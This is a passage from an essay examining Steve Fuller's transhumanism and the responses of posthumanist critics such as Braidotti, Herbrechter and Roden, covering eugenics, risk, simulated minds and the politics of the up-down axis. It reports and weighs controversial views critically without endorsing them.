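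Fuller gave a better answer in 2020, when he told FUTURES Podcast that risky research might cause "a lot of carnage", that transhumanists should say so openly, and that they should take the risks themselves even if only later generations benefit. Lynch's complaint is much weaker if the people who suffer have volunteered. It still applies to people who live near a polluting factory, and to children whose parents altered their genes.

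Harms do not always teach a useful lesson, either. In *Humanity 2.0*, Fuller recommends "moral entrepreneurship", in which someone who has done evil recycles it into good. One of his examples is Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Vietnam War, who later ran the World Bank and lent money to poor countries. Remedios points out that many of those countries could not repay the loans and that some of their governments were corrupt.

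Frodeman adds that since the invention of the atom bomb, a single mistake could destroy humanity and leave nobody to learn from it. Fuller describes human progress as a "bold hypothesis", the philosopher Karl Popper's term for a claim with a large risk of being proved wrong. The longer humanity survives against the odds, he argues, the more likely it is that we know what we are doing. But a species that had merely been lucky would have the same record of survival. Fuller was willing to consider a precautionary rule for at least one technology. When a listener asked him in 2020 about deadlier biological weapons, he said he didn't want them and suggested that an international arms agreement might be one way to stop them.

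### Eugenics

Fuller's defence of eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by influencing who has children, has caused more offence than any other part of his argument. In his 2016 reply to Lynch, Fuller describes a history in two stages. Thomas Malthus, the clergyman who wrote about population, saw natural selection as an external force that removed people who had followed their passions and had too many children. In the twentieth century the statistician Ronald Fisher, a Calvinist and a eugenicist, wanted people to do the selecting themselves, by asking whether another child would benefit everyone and choosing not to have it if not. Fuller thinks people who learned to do this would become more godlike.

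Fuller acknowledged that readers might find this "totally scary". He thought the Nazi atrocities "cloud our judgement", but he also criticised the crude ideas of ability and disability that even welfare-state eugenicists had used, and the resulting policies. He still believed that society was moving in this direction, and "to a better place".

Fuller's critics have sometimes overstated his claims. In Utopia or Dystopia's *Was Nazi Evil Unique?*, Rick Searle quotes a passage from *Humanity 2.0* on the need to envisage "a transformation in the normative image of Nazi Germany". Searle takes this as a plea to reassess the Nazi legacy, but the quoted sentences are about how later generations may come to see the regime and do not defend what it did. Searle's summary of *The Proactionary Imperative* gives a clearer idea of what Fuller wants. Fuller and Lipinska call for a reassessment of the progressive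 side of early eugenics. They also propose "hedgenetics", a scheme in which groups collectively own their genetic inheritance and profit when others study it, and they would honour people who sacrifice themselves in medical experiments much as we honour soldiers.

Searle objects on practical grounds that thousands of genes influence a trait such as intelligence, so nobody can easily breed or edit for it. He also argues that if loose rules on human experiments sped up medicine, the Soviet Union should have led the world in it. Fuller's position also has an internal problem. He usually says that proactionary thinkers would let the population grow indefinitely, but Fisher's conscientious parents, who give up a child for the common good, sound more like the precautionary people on the other side of his political axis.

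Letting parents decide freely is also very different from having the state decide for them. Fuller's account begins with legislators and only later reaches the public. Many twentieth-century governments that tried eugenics never got past that first stage and sterilised people by force.

### The case without God

Lynch reports that Fuller is willing to treat God as merely a useful assumption, which motivates people to transform the world as if God had created it for their use. In *Nietzschean Meditations* he considers what transhumanists should do if they can't make that assumption. As he explained to FUTURES Podcast, people who believed they bore God's image took up science and then learned from it that they were animals. Friedrich Nietzsche saw that humans had lost the God who gave them their special status and could not regain that status through science. Fuller concludes that they have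 to re-establish it themselves. The *Übermensch*, or superman, is Nietzsche's name for someone who can do this and overcome the dread of having no fixed nature or goal.

The argument from Scotus fails after this change, because there is no longer a divine mind for human minds to resemble. Fuller can keep his history of science, but he loses his explanation of why the universe is intelligible and would need one like Lynch's. Julian Huxley's argument is unaffected. The argument about risk becomes much less comforting, because without a larger plan some suffering will be wasted. Fuller accepts this. He admires Nietzsche for seeing that people who take great risks may fail and die, and he criticises transhumanists who assume that paradise is near.

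Without God, human standing also becomes something people claim for themselves. A posthumanist can decline to claim it, and Fuller can no longer say she is mistaken about what humans are, only that her way of life is smaller and less ambitious than his. Lynch thinks that faith has merely changed its object. He wrote in 2021 that a programme that relies on wormholes or computers that preserve consciousness requires as great a leap of faith as belief in God, and that those who believe in it should do the work.

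Frodeman's main objection applies whether or not God exists. He argues, following Martin Heidegger, that being human means caring for things and needing care in return. In his view, immortals would need no care, so transhumanism would end humanity whether it succeeded or failed. This goes too far, since a person who never aged could still be lonely or injured. Frodeman is more persuasive when he says that elders who stayed young forever would disrupt relations between generations.

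Fuller largely agrees with him about that. In the 2020 interview he said that new generations bring new ideas because they arrive without the memories of the old, and that a world of undying people with perfect memories would be "a nightmare for any young person". The exceptionalism he cares about is that of the species, so people who could live forever might have a moral duty to make room for others. He suggested that those who insisted on staying alive could colonise other planets.

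## The posthumanist case and the disputes over Fuller's line

Lynch and Frodeman object mainly to the harm Fuller's programme would do, while critical posthumanists reject its premise that being human confers a special standing worth extending.

### The case against "the human"

Braidotti begins *The Posthuman* (2013) by pointing out that some people have not always counted as human and that some still don't fully count. By "human" she means the Enlightenment idea of a rational individual who is also a citizen with rights and property. An enslaved man in eighteenth-century Virginia belonged to *Homo sapiens*, but the law treated him as property. On her account, some members of the species have used "human" as a rank that they gave themselves and withheld from others.

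Fuller accepts much of this history. In the discussion below his IEET essay *We May Look Crazy to Them, But They Look Like Zombies* (2015), he told readers that academic posthumanists oppose humanism in practice, which has meant a world that white men ran, but "not necessarily in theory". He wants transhumanists to recover what was always good in humanism. Cary Wolfe thinks the theory is also at fault. In a passage that *On Progress and Reason* quotes, he argues that humanists try to secure respect for everyone by describing a normal human subject, and that this very description gives people grounds to discriminate.

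Both views have some merit. If respect depends on reason, people with severe dementia have a weak claim to respect, however generously anyone applies the rule. But abolitionists and suffragists usually demanded to be counted as human, which suggests that the idea of the human was useful to them. Herbrechter, in *Perfectibilities, or, How (Not) to Improve Humans*, concedes that people can defend the freedom to speak, protest and disobey only in humanist terms.

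Posthumanists also think humanists misdescribe the body. Herbrechter says that we are our bodies, that they survive only by taking in other living things and minerals, and that microbes give them "fuzzy edges". If he is right, it is misleading to call the body a platform that human powers happen to run on. Fuller could answer that technology may free us from our present dependence. But an uploaded mind would still need a machine, and the machine would need electricity, metals and people or robots to repair it. Uploading might still be possible and good, but it would replace one set of dependencies with another rather than make anyone self-sufficient.

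Another charge is that transhumanists make humanism's faults worse. Herbrechter traces their hopes to "perfectibility", Jean-Jacques Rousseau's word for the human ability to develop other abilities. Rousseau thought this ability had no particular goal and caused much of our misery. Later Enlightenment writers reinterpreted it as a steady tendency to improve, and Herbrechter thinks transhumanists have merely taken that idea to its logical conclusion. He endorses the philosopher Michael Hauskeller's objection that we have no standard for judging what a "better human" would be. A woman who never forgot anything would have a better memory, but she might find it harder to forgive people.

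In an interview quoted in Velcro City's *An audience with Saint Donna*, Donna Haraway similarly says that techno-utopians like Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, "remain remarkably humanist". Fuller would take this as a compliment, since he describes transhumanism as raising humanism to the next level. Wolfe calls posthumanism "the opposite of transhumanism", so the two sides broadly agree on where the line runs but disagree about which side of it people should want to be on.

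### Do posthumanists want to dissolve into nature?

Fuller is less reliable about what posthumanists want. He is right that they deny that humans have a privileged rank, but he also tends to portray them as wanting humans to sink back into nature.

This is a poor description of Haraway, who Fuller says made posthumanism respectable in universities. She doesn't accept the label. The Brooklyn Rail (2017) quotes her as saying "I am a compostist, not a posthumanist". Compost is her image of many kinds of creature living and decaying together. In *Tentacular Thinking*, she says posthumanism makes her unhappy, although she has learned from work done under that name. In Laura Flanders' *Donna Haraway on Cyborgs Oddkin Resisting the Monoculture of the Mind* (2026), she said she had never sympathised with anti-technology views. She rejected a "return" to nature as a barely secularised story about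 Eden, and was equally dismissive of escaping history through a technological apocalypse.

Herbrechter is not eager to go back either. He describes one camp that would shrink the economy and let the land return to the wild, and another that would speed up the collapse in the hope of a fresh start. He calls both nihilistic because they reject the world as it is. He wants people to be sceptical about technology without fearing it.

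Braidotti's case is more mixed. She told the podcast The Good Robot that she is "very much a technophilic person", and in *The Posthuman* she warns readers not to confuse philosophical anti-humanism with hatred of humanity. Her example of such hatred is a Finnish teenager who murdered eight people at his school after posting a video of himself in a T-shirt that read "Humanity is overrated". But elsewhere in the book she writes that humans truly yearn to disappear by merging into a "generative flow of becoming". Fuller could fairly quote that passage in his defence, though it is about giving up a separate self, which someone could do without giving up technology.

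### A thousand people on one machine

Fuller himself gives some of the best reasons to doubt that extending human powers preserves humanity. He told FUTURES Podcast in 2020 that if de Grey and Kurzweil achieved everything they hope for, they could "start undermining" human exceptionalism.

In de Grey's case, the problem is that longer lives would mean losing new generations and their new ideas. Fuller considers the ability to rethink the world radically to be part of what makes us human, so individuals could live longer while humanity as a whole lost some of what set it apart.

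In Kurzweil's case, Fuller asks what "added value" humans would have once silicon minds were running. He compares this with the fear that machines will take over work in medicine and law. Herbrechter advises resisting, because he thinks we give up a piece of ourselves whenever we accept that AI matches humans at something. This is an odd position for a posthumanist, since it makes human worth depend on outperforming machines. Braidotti's posthumanism holds up better if machines become clever, because it never based concern for people on their superior reasoning, while Fuller has to hope that the machines will count as human too.

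The hardest case for Fuller comes from his 2016 article on morphological freedom, where a thousand simulated people share a computer and together need about as much energy as one living person. Fuller doesn't calculate that figure, and his reasoning has a gap. If brains are alike, the computer can store their common structure once, but it still has to compute each person's thoughts separately unless they are thinking the same thing. The savings would probably be greatest where the people differed least. Fuller treats their eventual merger into a hive mind as an unintended consequence, but pressure to save energy would push them towards it.

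Fuller uses John Locke's political philosophy to explain why this matters. Locke thought people were roughly equal because each is strong in some ways and vulnerable in others, so they need one another about equally. He also tied responsibility to the individual. Before then, Fuller writes, a noble accused of murder might negotiate a settlement, while the authorities might lock up a group of serfs until one of them confessed.

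If one of the thousand simulated people commits a fraud after they have begun to acquire one another's memories, forty of them might remember planning it. A court could switch off the machine, but that would punish everyone, much as the authorities punished the serfs. If the court insisted on finding the one guilty person, there might be no such person. Fuller accepts that morphological freedom fits collective responsibility better than Locke's individual responsibility.

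Voting would be just as awkward. Fuller borrows a rule from the British music charts, which counted a hundred streams of a song as one download. Under his version, a simulated person would have a hundredth of the vote of a person in a biological body. The thousand would then have ten votes between them, ten times as many as the one living person whose energy budget they matched. If they merged completely, it would be hard to say whether the resulting mind deserved one vote, ten or a thousand. Fuller admits that his rule covers only a very simple society.

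The thousand might reason and remember better than anyone alive, but they would have lost much of the autonomy that Fuller has called a bottom-line condition for humanity. This supports Herbrechter's argument that nobody can become an individual without a partly separate body, and on this point the posthumanist defends the individual better than Fuller does. Fuller's hive also looks rather like Braidotti's merging self, which *On Progress and Reason* finds worrying.

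Fuller saw in 2015 the problem that people who pursue transhumanist goals could end up with posthumanism instead. He wrote that if transhumanists remove mortality, they will have to "reinvent humanity", because otherwise they are "just talking about 'posthumanism'".

### Futures that fit neither direction

David Roden thinks they could also arrive somewhere nobody can now describe. In *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism*, Roden (2010) defends "speculative posthumanism", the claim that our descendants could stop being human through a history of technical alteration. He counts artificial intelligences and uploaded minds as descendants, along with biological offspring. He claims only that this could happen, whereas transhumanists say people should pursue enhancement because it will probably make most lives better.

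Roden's main example comes from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. An intelligent machine might design a more intelligent one, which would design another, until the machines were as far beyond us as number theory is beyond a rat. Vinge suggests that such a mind might have no awareness of itself as a lasting subject. If so, it would make little sense to ask whether it was free or responsible, or whether its life was better than ours.

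Roden derives from this what he calls the "posthuman impasse". Transhumanist policies might help to produce such beings, so transhumanists have a duty to evaluate whether producing them would be good. But they can't do this if the beings are too strange to judge by human values.

Critical posthumanists such as the literary scholar Katherine Hayles reply that humans and their tools have always shaped each other, so there is no fixed human nature to leave behind. Roden agrees that humans have no fixed essence but thinks this makes radical change easier to imagine, since a species without an essence can still turn into another species.

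Fuller could reply that his two directions describe what people aim for, whereas Roden describes what they might get. The distinction would then still work for sorting aims, but it would be less useful for choosing between them, because someone who supports transhumanism on the grounds that it will extend human powers needs to know that the resulting powers will still be recognisably human.

Some people's aims also don't fit neatly into either transhumanism or posthumanism. In the discussion below Fuller's 2015 essay, one participant said that many transhumanists are Buddhists or inclined to Buddhism. Fuller objected that Buddhism "doesn't privilege human beings" and that Buddhists would do better to call themselves posthumanists. A reader who had belonged to Soka Gakkai, a Japanese Buddhist movement, answered that its members see enlightenment as a constant struggle against personal and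 social limits. Fuller thanked her and promised to read more. Her example suggests that people can strive to exceed human limits without believing that humans outrank other beings. Pearce holds roughly the same position.

### The "zombies" essay

The essay those readers were discussing is Fuller's most notorious piece about his opponents. It concerns ordinary people who expect to live no more than a hundred years, think this is natural and desirable, and believe that bigger changes are more likely to do more harm than good. Fuller asks his fellow transhumanists to suppose that these people are wrong on all three counts. He concludes that, to a transhumanist, they are zombies, because they live within a limit they have largely imposed on themselves.

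He lists three ways of dealing with zombies: kill them, avoid them or enable them "to be fully alive". Avoiding them looks easiest, but they compete for the resources that longevity research needs, which he says is why killing has always been "such an attractive option". He never recommends killing them. He writes that most transhumanists would probably find the third option "most palatable", and most of the remaining text is about how to persuade the zombies. He compares this to convincing people in a poor country to restructure their society so that they live to eighty instead of forty.

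Some readers accused him of preparing a justification for genocide. Fuller replied that he was being ironic and wanted to show transhumanists what their own beliefs implied. The text supports him, since an author who wanted opponents dead would hardly end by asking how to win them over. But he also said in the discussion, without any obvious irony, that he was "indeed with Stalin" about breaking eggs to make an omelette, and that political violence was regrettable but sometimes necessary. He said that those who use it must answer for the damage and compensate the victims. By 2020 he was criticising transhumanists who call people crazy for refusing to live forever.

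Roden replied to the essay online as turingcop, in *Politics as Zombie Warfare*. He overstated Fuller's enthusiasm for killing, presenting it as in many ways the most attractive of the three options, but his main objection doesn't depend on this. He argues that transhumanists inherit a commitment to autonomy and reason from humanism, and that this obliges them to practise public reason. They must offer arguments that reasonable opponents could accept, and be ready to change their own minds if the opponents argue better. Roden doesn't rule out political violence, but he says its defenders would have to justify it in the same way. Someone who thinks of opponents as zombies has already decided that they have nothing to teach, even if the plan is only to persuade them.

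Fuller could reply that he only asked readers to suppose that the sceptics were wrong. But he also suggested that the exercise might guide how transhumanists should deal with sceptics "now", before anyone knows who is right. Roden's objection is strong against that step. For example, a woman of seventy who doubts that a longevity drug is safe may have read the trial results more carefully than the people selling it.

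Roden also argues from his own posthumanism that if future agents could be very unlike us, some might have no use for a longer life. Even now, a person could rationally choose an alteration that shortened her life, perhaps to settle on another planet. So he sees no reason to treat one attitude to life extension as the only right one.

### From the human to Life

In the discussion of the zombies essay, Fuller insisted that transhumanism "is still anthropocentric, when it gets right down to it". Thomas (2025) disputes this in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*. He draws on Hayles and on Dan Zimmer, a scholar of the up-down axis, who both trace the change to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of self-regulating systems. Its founders described animals, machines and societies all as systems that process information to keep themselves in order.

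According to Zimmer, people on both sides then put Life at the centre instead of humans. Down-wingers valued the complex systems that living things form together. Up-wingers valued information processing and came to see humans as "the tool Life crafted to break out of earthbound biological limitations". This view can lead to predictions like that of the roboticist Hans Moravec, quoted in *On Progress and Reason*, that present-day humans will be left behind "like the second stage of a rocket".

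Moravec is keen on technology, but he cares more about what comes after humans than about humans themselves. Fuller can still call him a transhumanist if "human" means a set of powers that a machine might have. Thomas would partly agree, because he thinks up-wingers now give intelligence the special standing that humanists gave to humans. But if any sufficiently intelligent being counts as human, there is little difference between extending humanity and replacing it. Fuller's own 2016 article also links the demand for morphological freedom to cybernetics, which makes it harder for him to dismiss Thomas's history.

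Thomas is less fair about the "Republic of Humanity", Fuller's name for a future society in which humans, animals and machines could all be citizens. He quotes Fuller as saying that a being's "capacity for self-assertion against a countervailing force" makes it worthy of rights. Thomas concludes that anyone outside the controlling elite would have "no right to an existence at all". The quoted words don't support that conclusion, and Fuller told FUTURES Podcast that he was looking for a standard by which very different beings could recognise one another as equals. But he also said that citizens of a republic typically earn their place, and a man with advanced dementia might lack the capacity for self-assertion. Braidotti's complaint about who gets to count as human also applies to this republic.

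Thomas also reports a dispute that complicates Fuller's political axis. Longtermists, who greatly value a vast future, worry that superintelligent AI could destroy it. "Effective accelerationists" want to build such AI as fast as possible and mock the longtermists as doomers. Both groups have up-wing ambitions, but the longtermists are precautionary about the technology that matters most to them. Fuller had noticed the same tension in Bostrom, whom he accused of promoting superintelligence while warning that it would destroy us.

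Thomas sympathises with the down-wingers but advises them to reject the choice between up and down. He thinks it hides older questions about power and equality, and he argues that up-wing ideas have helped an authoritarian right in Silicon Valley and Washington. Haraway's view of solar farms illustrates his point. She told her interviewer that they may be better than fracking in Monterey County, California, but that she also knows where the minerals for renewable energy come from and under what conditions. Before deciding whether to build one, she would want to examine the whole supply chain, and neither an up-wing nor a down-wing outlook would settle the question.
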